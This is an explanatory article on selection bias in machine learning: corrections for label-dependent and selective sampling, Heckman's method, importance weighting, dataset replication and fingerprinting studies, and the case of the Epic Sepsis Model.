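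The correction is easy because the developer knows the sampling rates. Lions were four times as likely as other pictures to stay in the dataset, so the odds of a lion are four times too high for every kind of picture. If the program estimates the chance of a lion at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the true odds are 1 to 4, a chance of 20%. Sklar builds this adjustment into the training. He reports that the company Foursquare used it to estimate how likely a person was to visit a particular chain of shops on a given day, after keeping only some of the days without a visit because they were so much more common.

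If the sampling rates are unknown, the same data could come from different populations. Suppose 75% of the patients with certain symptoms in a clinic's records have an infection. Perhaps 75% of all patients with those symptoms have it, and the clinic records everyone at the same rate. Or perhaps only half have it, and the clinic records 30% of the infected and 10% of the rest. Data from more patients would not distinguish these cases, because both produce records with the same infection rate. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) use this kind of argument to prove more generally that, without further assumptions, P(Y | X) can be recovered from the selected data alone if and only if Y and S are independent given X.

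Selection on the label often leaves the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, unchanged. Suppose 20 of 100 smokers and 10 of 100 non-smokers have a disease. The odds are 20 to 80 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If a researcher includes everyone who is ill and a tenth of the healthy people, the odds become 20 to 8 and 10 to 9, and the ratio is still 2.25. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, and *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives more general conditions under which the odds ratio can be recovered. But the researcher can't calculate a smoker's actual risk from the sample alone, since 20% of smokers in the population have the disease, compared with 71% in the study.

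### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

Many datasets have features for everyone but outcomes only for people selected by an earlier decision. A hospital has test results only for patients a doctor chose to test, and data on a treatment's side effects only for patients who received it. These outcomes, called *selective labels*, cause bias when the person deciding used information that is related to the outcome but missing from the records.

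Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files. In an interview, half of them strike the loan officer as reliable, and 5% of these would default. Of the other half, 25% would default, so the true rate for this kind of file is 15%. The officer lends to 90% of the first half and 10% of the second. The bank has 500 loans with about 35 defaults, a rate of 7%. A model trained on these loans will predict 7% for every such applicant. If the bank replaces the interviews with this model, it will have about twice as many defaults as it expects. Weighting the loans by what is in their files can't correct this, because the files are identical and every loan gets the same weight.

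If the officer had recorded the impression for every applicant, the bank could have recovered the right figure. Bareinboim and colleagues give the general formula. Let C be some extra information such that S no longer depends on Y once X and C are known. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over all values of C. The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from unselected data, such as a census or, here, the notes on all applicants. For the bank this gives 5% × 0.5 + 25% × 0.5 = 15%. It works only because the officer lent to a few people who seemed unreliable. If the officer had refused them all, the bank would have no figure for their defaults.

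If the bank replaces the officer with a fixed cut-off, it will never observe repayment by anyone below the cut-off, so its next model will have no labels for them. The bank could fill this gap by lending to a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and counting each of those loans 50 times in the training data, though it would have to accept some extra losses.

The formula requires a researcher to know which variables affect selection. Bareinboim and colleagues express this knowledge in a diagram of causes and effects and concede that drawing one is demanding. They argue that every method of recovery relies on such knowledge, whether or not its users say so. Zadrozny similarly advises that the features include everything doctors use to decide who gets a treatment, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome.

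#### Heckman's correction

Economists tried to correct for unrecorded causes of selection long before machine learning researchers did. Heckman (1977) considers women's wages in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a famous article in 1979. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs, and the unrecorded traits that lead a woman to take a job may also affect what she earns. Heckman observes that economists usually knew about such problems but ignored them in their calculations and added a verbal caution to the results.

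Heckman's method treats the effect of selection as a missing variable in the wage equation. It assumes that unrecorded influences on wages and on the decision to work follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve. The average wage of women with characteristics X who work is then

Xβ + ρ × σ × λ.

Xβ is the average wage that all women with these characteristics could earn. σ is the standard deviation of the unrecorded influences on wages, and ρ is their correlation with the unrecorded influences on working. λ depends only on the chance that such a woman works, and it falls as that chance rises, from 0.80 if half of them work to 0.20 if 90% do. If σ is $4 an hour and ρ is 0.5, the observed average is $1.60 too high where half the women work, but only about $0.40 too high where 90% do.

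The researcher first uses data on women with and without jobs to estimate each woman's chance of working. The researcher then calculates each woman's λ from that estimate and includes it as a variable in an ordinary regression on the wages of those who work. In Heckman's data on American women aged 30 to 44, selection mattered for estimates of how much women work but made little difference to estimates of hourly wages.

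The method allows selection to depend on unrecorded features, but it assumes linear relationships and a bell-curve distribution instead. The researcher can't check the corrected estimates against the wages that women without jobs would have earned, because those wages are missing from the data. Newer methods also need some substitute for the missing labels. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) uses unlabelled cases from the target population, and the accuracy of its estimated selection probabilities again depends on how often the rarest kind of case occurs.

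### Weights in large neural networks

Even correct importance weights may have little effect on what a neural network learns. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weighting changed the share of test pictures that the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relationship to that share. They also combined nine networks by majority vote for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of these 17 combined models agreed on the label of a given test picture, compared with 78% of single networks trained with the same weighting but different random seeds.

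Weights matter when a model has to trade mistakes on some cases against mistakes on others. A large network can learn to classify every training picture correctly, so it faces no such trade-off. Earlier theory had shown that weights lose their effect in linear models that can do the same. Long training leads these models to the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, and that boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a theory of why the effect of weights also fades in deep networks.

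Byrd and Lipton found the same fading when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops a network from becoming ever more confident, restored some of the weights' influence. But the effect of a given weight then depends on the penalty's strength, and they know of no principled way to choose a strength that produces the intended correction. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the weights' influence.

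These results concern networks that go through their training data many times, until they fit it almost perfectly. Large language models typically make only a few passes over a very large body of text and don't fit it that closely, so the results don't show that weighting is useless for them. The results also don't affect the use of weights in testing, because a weighted test score is an average of a finished model's mistakes, calculated the same way for a neural network as for a straight line.

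### When the selection probabilities are known

If a researcher draws the sample by lottery, nobody has to estimate the weights or argue about what caused selection. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a way to estimate a population total from such a sample. Each sampled case i is divided by πᵢ, its chance of entering the sample, and the results are added up:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ.

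Case i appears in a share πᵢ of all the samples the lottery could produce and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ each time, so its average contribution over all samples is yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any population, as long as every πᵢ is above zero.

Suppose hospital A takes 20,000 scans a year and B takes 80,000. The developer draws 500 from each by lottery and has experts label them. A scan from A had a 1 in 40 chance of selection and a scan from B had 1 in 160. With true accuracies of 95% and 60%, the model will make about 25 mistakes on A's scans and 200 on B's. The estimated total is

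25 × 40 + 200 × 160 = 33,000 mistakes in 100,000 scans,

or an accuracy of 67%. This is correct even if the developer has never heard that B's severe cases are harder, because the lottery includes them in about the right proportion. The margin of error is 3.5 points, larger than for the 10,000 weighted scans, but the result from those scans was 8 points off.

Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to machine learning. A national statistics office might train a model on a sample and use its predictions for everybody else to estimate a national total. These predictions can be too high or too low on average even if the sample is perfectly random, because learning methods aim for small errors on individual cases and not for a correct total. Their remedy for a simple random sample has four steps:

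1. Draw the sample from the population by lottery.
2. Split it at random into a training part and a test part, train the model, and record its errors on the test part. Repeat this many times.
3. Average the models' predictions for each case outside the sample.
4. Subtract the average test error from those predictions.

The last step works because the lottery makes the test cases comparable with the cases outside the sample. Zhang and colleagues call this property *representative training*. This requires no assumption about a true distribution or a correct model. They also give a version for samples in which cases had unequal but known chances of selection.

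They tested the correction on a simulated population of 10,000 with an average value of 4.11, drawing 100 random samples of 1,000. The model predicted each value from the five most similar of only 50 training cases. Its estimates of the population average were 0.80 too low on average without the correction and 0.09 too low with it. Much of that 0.09 may be due to chance, since the plain sample average, which is unbiased in theory, was 0.07 too low in the same samples. The corrected estimates also had about half the mean squared error of the plain sample average.

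In a second test, the model classified satellite images as showing coffee fields or not. The accuracy estimated from samples of 200 images was, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy on the remaining 9,800. But correcting the total made individual classifications less accurate, by about 2 points with two sets of features and 0.2 with the best set. The population was 10,000 images from an existing collection, so the guarantee covers that collection and not coffee fields in general.

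### Selection in two stages

Selection often happens more than once, and correcting only the most visible stage leaves the bias from the others. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) studies this in *federated learning*, which trains a shared model on many devices, such as phones, without collecting their data. In each round, a server sends the model to some phones, each phone trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them.

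A phone must first be enrolled, which depends on such things as its hardware, its software and its owner's consent. It must then take part in a given round, which may depend on its battery and its connection. Its overall chance of contributing is the chance of enrolment multiplied by the chance that an enrolled phone takes part. Suppose half of all phones are new and half are old:

| | New phones | Old phones |
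|---|---|---|
| Chance of enrolment | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that an enrolled phone takes part | 50% | 25% |
| Overall chance of contributing | 30% | 5% |
| Share of contributions without weights | 86% | 14% |
| Share after correcting for participation only | 75% | 25% |
| Share after correcting for both stages | 50% | 50% |

According to Morishita, earlier work on federated learning has mostly dealt with participation, which is easier to correct than enrolment because the server can observe which enrolled phones take part. Morishita proves that if enrolment is uneven and the weights don't account for it, further rounds of training can't remove the resulting error. This error grows with the square of the error in the weights, and it is larger when phones hold very different data. In simulations, correcting for participation alone helped, but the remaining error grew as enrolment became more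 uneven. Correcting for both enrolment and participation gave results close to those obtained with the true probabilities.

The simulations used artificial data and a simple model. The full correction also needs information about individual phones that never enrolled, which a company often won't have. Without it, Morishita instead weights the enrolled phones to match known totals, such as the share of each type of device in the population. This closed much of the gap in the simulations, where the characteristics that drove enrolment also explained much of the difference between phones' data, but it became unreliable when the totals were too inaccurate. The weighting also can't correct for differences that the totals don't cover, for example if owners who refuse consent use their phones differently from owners of the same model who agree.

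## How much accuracy is lost when data are collected again or from elsewhere?

Researchers can measure the effect of selection directly by testing trained models on separately collected data. In the mildest version of this experiment, they repeat the original dataset's collection procedure to gather new data.

### Rebuilding a well-known test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two standard collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed a given class, using instructions based on the originals.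 The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The margin of error for 10,000 images is at most 1 point, so chance can't explain these drops.

Developers had been tuning models on the same test images for years, and might have adapted them to those particular images. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact, the better models tended to lose slightly less. The ImageNet results lie close to the line

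new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, though they can't rule out a form of adaptation that costs every model about the same.

They illustrate how rankings can survive such a change. Give each image a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

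Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy but leaves their ranking unchanged. On the scale inside the brackets, the best model fell from 0.95 to 0.59, and AlexNet, a much weaker network, fell from 0.16 to −0.15. The drops of 0.36 and 0.31 are similar, so the difference between the two models changed less than either score did.

The workers' choices also gave each image a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues used this to build three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three by hand:

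| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of original ImageNet images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From images that at least 70% of workers had selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

This one choice changes the result by as much as 14 points, which is about the spread among nearly all the tested convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. The main result, a drop of 11 to 14 points, comes from the set in the first row because that set was meant to be the fairest copy of the original.

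### Selection bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that this copy did not match the original. They compare the problem to sorting coins. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and a second holds 10,240 fair coins. To find coins in the second pile that match the first, someone flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About ten fair coins will pass. They now have the same record as the trick coins, but in later flips they will land heads only about half the time.

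Recht and colleagues estimated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it, from as few as ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The Flickr pool contained many poor examples, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs out. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score.

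A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, where they tend to be higher. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows ImageNet's distribution and the rest follows the pool's. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, ImageNet's share is 10/14, or about 71%, and the pool's is 29%. Using more workers reduces the error, but no finite number eliminates it.

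Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The copy's average selection frequency, which had been slightly higher than the original's in the first study (73% against 71%), was now lower (80.7% against 85.2%). When they reweighted the copy to match the original on the new frequencies, the average accuracy drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new frequencies are still somewhat noisy, and using a statistical model that allows for this, they estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Using only five of the original workers per image, which makes the matching noisier, increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

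If this is right, the models perform better on new pictures than the first study suggested, but a hidden difference of about 5 points in selection frequency lowered accuracy by about 8 points, even though the study had tried to control for that variable. The error was hard to detect in the original data because the researchers had used the same noisy scores to choose the images and to check the match.

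### Telling datasets apart

If two datasets were random samples from the same population, a classifier could only guess which one a new item came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, and it identified the source of new images correctly 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets had different purposes, such as showing whole scenes or single objects. But even with only cars cropped from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Side views of cars were strongly overrepresented in Caltech-101, for example, and racing cars in ImageNet.

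Later datasets were far larger and more varied, but it became easier for computers to tell which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used a million training images from each of three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. As a control, they also trained a network to tell apart three random subsets of YFCC. The network could memorise small training sets, but on new images it did no better than chance.

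Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, did the same with text for training language models. The datasets C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers removed duplicates and low-quality text in similar ways.

| Datasets | Guessing | Classifier | People |
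|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC and DataComp (images) | 33% | 84.7% | 45.4% |
| C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb (text) | 33% | 74.8% | not tested |
| C4 and FineWeb (text) | 50% | 88% | 63% |

The people were machine learning researchers: 20 for the images, who could browse labelled examples as they worked, but only two for the text.

If a classifier beats chance at telling which dataset new items came from, the datasets follow different distributions. A formal statistical test is based on the same idea. At most one of the datasets can be a random sample of any given population, but the result doesn't show which one, and there may be none. A score at chance wouldn't show that the datasets are representative either. For example, a classifier couldn't tell apart two random halves of the town's 1,000 volunteers, though neither half represents the town.

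The classifier's accuracy at telling archives apart is also a poor measure of how much the difference between them matters. If an archive stamps its logo on every scan, a classifier will recognise it every time, even if its patients are just like everyone else's. Suppose instead that two archives have no logos, but one takes 60% of its scans from hospital A and 40% from hospital B, and the other does the reverse. A classifier that recognises the hospital perfectly can name the archive only 60% of the time. Yet a diagnostic model that is 95% accurate at A and 70% at B will be 85% accurate on the first archive and 80% on the second.

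Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that traces of resizing, a cue like the logo, explain most of Liu and He's result. Original image sizes differ between collections, and shrinking the images to a common size leaves faint traces. They trained three networks that identified the source correctly 84% to 87% of the time, then tested them on 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of these textures to DataComp. They assigned about half of a second batch, of 640 by 640 pixels, to CC, where that size is typical. When the researchers shrank every image further and enlarged it again before training, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Liu and He had tried to remove such traces with blurring, noise and lower resolution, and their classifier still reached 68% accuracy on images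 reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. However, those distortions may not have removed the marks of resizing.

To compare content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained to describe an image similarly before and after cropping or recolouring. They sorted the descriptions into three clusters without using the dataset names, then matched each cluster to a dataset. The best matching was right for 47% of images, which they call near chance, although it is well above the 33% expected from guessing. The method could also easily miss real differences. For example, if the clusters correspond to people, products and landscapes, two datasets with different shares of each will still overlap in all three. The experiments show that 84.7% greatly overstates the difference in content, but they don't give a reliable figure for that difference.

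Formatting similarly helps classifiers tell text datasets apart. One classifier's accuracy at distinguishing C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72% after Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other layout. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63%, so vocabulary differs too. Language models also reproduce differences between datasets in the text they generate. When three models, each trained on a different dataset, generated new text, a classifier trained on the original datasets identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

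A dataset's signature can be dangerous when it correlates with the label. If most of the cancers in a pooled collection of breast scans come from one source, a model can score well by recognising the source. To check for this, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) keeps a screening model's image encoder and preparation steps but replaces the labels "normal" and "abnormal" with the names of the three datasets the scans came from.

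### Training in one place and testing in another

A more direct measure of harm is how well a model trained on one dataset performs on another. Torralba and Efros tested this on six image datasets using average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a model ranks the pictures with a car above those without one. The average score for recognising cars was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

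Changing the dataset sometimes raised the score. A model trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets, because two of them had very easy pictures. The score on a new dataset therefore depends both on how hard its cases are and on how well the training data prepared the model for them.

It helps to compare models on the same test data. Mansour and Heckel trained equally large language models on different datasets and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new text from RefinedWeb, the model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35.1 and the one trained on C4 had 46.1. On C4 text, the C4 model had 30.5 and the RefinedWeb model had 34.2. Liu and He likewise found that on each of six image datasets, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest error.

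Other researchers divide data along existing boundaries, such as those between hospitals, countries or years. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) summarises three influential benchmarks of this kind. WILDS (2021) showed that models for images, text and graphs often perform poorly on data from a new hospital, country or period. TableShift (2023) showed the same for tabular data, and that the loss in performance was related to label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. WhyShift (2023) divided the loss into components and showed that concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), was the main component in many real tables.

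The findings of TableShift and WhyShift are compatible, because a change in how common an outcome is usually changes P(Y | X) too, as in the earlier example of the infection test. WhyShift's result casts doubt on correcting a dataset with importance weights based on features, since those weights assume that P(Y | X) stays the same.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, measured natural shifts between 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,500 intensive-care patients from one hospital to predict which patients would die, and tested them on 400 patients from another. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models usually did worse when trained on another hospital's data than on the test hospital's own. Training on data from hospital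 199 lowered the AUC by 0.04 for hospital 338, but raised it by 0.06 for hospital 73.

That gain may have occurred because few patients died at hospital 73. The death rate there was 1.9%, so 1,500 patients would include about 28 deaths for a model to learn from. But 400 test patients would include only about eight deaths, so the measured gain is imprecise. The hospitals' patients differed greatly; the share who were Black ranged from 1% to 53%. Yet differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how much performance would change between a pair of hospitals.

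### Skewing the training data on purpose

In a natural split, the training data and the target population both change, so a low score may just mean that the new population is harder to predict. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues keep the population fixed and change only the training data. They start with 200 public tables, 80 of them with a number to predict, such as a house price, and 120 with a category. For each table, the procedure is:

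1. Split the table at random into two halves. Keep one as the test set and treat it as a sample of the population.
2. Fit a linear model to the other half and note the coefficient of each feature, which is the change in the prediction when that feature rises by one unit.
3. Choose a feature and a distortion: strengthen its coefficient, weaken it or reverse its sign.
4. Score every case in the training half by how strongly it would push the coefficient in the chosen direction.
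5. Fit a new model to the cases with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. If the coefficient hasn't changed enough, add the next batch and try again, until it has or no cases are left.

For a positive coefficient that the researchers want to reverse, the score is

−(actual value − predicted value) × feature.

Suppose the first model predicts higher prices for larger houses, and floor area is measured from the average. A house 100 square metres above average that sold for $50,000 less than predicted scores 100 × 50,000 = 5 million. A house 20 square metres below average that sold for $50,000 more than predicted scores −20 × −50,000 = 1 million. A large house that sold for more than predicted has a negative score. The procedure therefore collects large houses that sold for less than predicted and small houses that sold for more, until price appears to fall with size. Every record is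 genuine, but selection depends on the features and the label together, so weighting by features cannot correct the bias.

The benchmark has about 15,500 of these skewed training sets. On average, a model trained on one of them had an AUC 0.18 to 0.24 lower than one trained on unskewed data, depending on the method. For numerical predictions, R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell by 0.35 to 0.45. It dropped from 0.52 to about 0.10 for ridge regression, a linear method, and from 0.47 to about 0.09 for a small neural network. The researchers tuned each model on cases held out from its own skewed data, so tuning did not reveal these losses.

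The figures below, from the detailed results, are AUCs for five methods on tables with two categories, when the researchers distorted the most important features and started from the top 10% of cases. The number of skewed sets is in brackets. The first three methods combine many decision trees.

| Method | Coefficient weakened | Coefficient reversed |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.89 → 0.71 (80) | 0.86 → 0.65 (13) |
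| LightGBM | 0.87 → 0.66 (103) | 0.86 → 0.62 (13) |
| Random forest | 0.88 → 0.69 (87) | 0.86 → 0.64 (13) |
| Logistic regression | 0.89 → 0.71 (56) | 0.85 → 0.53 (13) |
| Small neural network | 0.83 → 0.62 (81) | 0.90 → 0.57 (4) |

With a reversed coefficient, logistic regression did little better than random guessing. This is unsurprising, since the selection procedure chooses its cases with a linear model and logistic regression is also linear. The methods didn't all keep the same skewed sets, so the numbers in brackets differ and small differences between methods mean little.

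These averages don't show how much harm an ordinary convenience sample does. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded every set for which performance fell by less than 0.1, so the average loss had to be at least that large. In a separate analysis of 27 tables, which gives some idea of milder cases, distorting one of the least important features lowered AUC by less than 0.04 and R² by less than 0.07. A real collector also doesn't search for the cases that would mislead a model most. And a skewed set can contain as little as a tenth of the available cases, so part of the loss probably comes from having less data.

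The "populations" are public datasets, many of which were collected for convenience. One is a table of diabetes cases among Pima Indians, which can't represent patients in general. Judging by their names, several of the 200 tables are versions of the same diabetes or wine data, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests. The benchmark is still good evidence that selection can ruin a model without leaving a sign in the data, and that changing the learning method doesn't help much.

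Outside knowledge might help identify the coefficients that a skewed sample has changed most. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the coefficients from 300 skewed data sets and asked which looked suspicious. On average, its top five included 37% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 17% for random picks. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, since the tables are public and may have been in the model's training data.

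### When more data make a model worse

A hospital with too few patients to train a good model can add records from other hospitals. The new records reduce chance error, but they also bias the model towards the other hospitals' patients. Shen and colleagues call the choice of whether to add them the *data addition dilemma*.

The same trade-off appears in a much simpler task, estimating a hospital's death rate. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and the hospital adds nine times as many patients from neighbouring hospitals where the rate is 6%. The pooled estimate will be 0.9 percentage points too high on average.

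| The hospital's own patients | Typical error with own patients only | Typical error after adding the neighbours' |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,500 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The neighbours' records help the small hospital and harm the large one, although they are equally biased in both cases. Adding more of them would not help the large hospital, because the bias would grow towards a full point.

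Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source moves the training data further from the target population when, roughly, the new source is sufficiently further from the target than the existing data are. Earlier theory links a greater distance to a higher upper limit on a model's error. But the actual error can still fall, so the proof shows how extra data could make a model less accurate but does not establish when they will.

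In their experiments, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To choose sources in advance, they used a version of "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its average score to measure distance. Greater distance was associated with worse performance across hospitals, but the correlation was only −0.30, so distance accounted for about 9% of the variation.

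Shen and colleagues then used this distance measure to choose three hospitals at a time and added their patients to the training data. For hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of patients from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. The effect also depended on the type of model. For hospital 443, adding even the three most distant hospitals slightly improved a neural network. These comparisons are reported for only two hospitals and one task, so the distance measure is better for ranking candidate hospitals than for deciding whether to add any.

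Training on a mix of sources is safer when a model has to work on data from many places. Mansour and Heckel trained seven language models on one dataset each and an eighth on equal parts of all seven, using the same total amount of text for each model. On every dataset, the mixed model did slightly worse than the model trained on that dataset alone. On C4, for example, its perplexity was 32.8 against 30.5 (lower is better). But it had the lowest perplexity of all eight models on two outside benchmarks, one of Wikipedia articles and one covering sources from Twitter to computer code.

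The overall score can also improve while accuracy falls for some patients. Adding data from the three closest hospitals improved the AUC at hospital 199, but accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the loss at hospital 199. With only 400 test patients, a group can be so small that its accuracy depends on a few cases.

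## What has happened when models built on unrepresentative data were used?

In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a program that predicts *sepsis*, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. The Epic Sepsis Model uses patients' electronic records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and updates it several times an hour. Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The training data came from three health systems that Epic has not named. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

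### Why the Epic Sepsis Model fell short

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was not one of the three sources. They found an AUC of 0.63. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan IHPI summary of the study, adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who went on to have sepsis.

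In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) propose a way to bound such losses in advance. They point to the three health systems and suggest that Epic might have avoided the trouble if it could have foreseen how the model would perform across the United States. But they mention the model only as a motivating example and do not analyse it, and the Michigan researchers explained the gap differently. Singh said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Singh thought the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

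In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They first counted every score up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria.

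Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, so its scores could not influence treatment, and compared three official definitions of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions at four other health systems. Together these studies show how far the AUC moves when one thing changes and the rest stays the same:

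| What varied | What stayed the same | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores counted: all, before the sepsis criteria, before any sign of treatment | Version 1, Michigan patients | 0.87, 0.62, 0.47 | Kamran and colleagues |
| Definition of sepsis: Medicare's, the Sepsis-3 consensus, the CDC's | Version 2, Mass General Brigham patients | 0.94, 0.89, 0.85 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Patients: emergency visit only, admitted from emergency | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 | 0.92, 0.75 | Dutta and colleagues |
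| Unit: the whole visit, each single score | Version 2, Emory Healthcare, Sepsis-3 | 0.90, 0.76 | Wong and colleagues |
| Health system | Version 1, Sepsis-3 | from 0.65 to 0.84 | Wong and colleagues |

The training data were the same throughout each row. In the first row, leaving out scores from after the onset of sepsis lowers the AUC by 0.25, which is more than the whole gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 found at Michigan. Differences in timing and definition could therefore account for that gap without any sampling bias. (The final drop to 0.47 may be partly an artefact. Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score so far, and someone who stays for days without sepsis has more chances of a high score than someone whom doctors start treating within hours.)

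The last row is better evidence that the population matters. The same model, scored in the same way, reached 0.84 in one health system, slightly above Epic's own range, and 0.65 in another. So a model built on data from three conveniently available systems may have performed well in at least one new system, unless that system was one of the three.

Sepsis may be harder to predict in some hospitals, so the low scores elsewhere don't show that the training data were at fault. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be difficult to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people, which would make it hard to predict even with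 a model trained on a perfect sample. Results from the second version also support this explanation. All four health systems had tuned it on their own patients, yet its AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was lowest at the two large referral hospitals.

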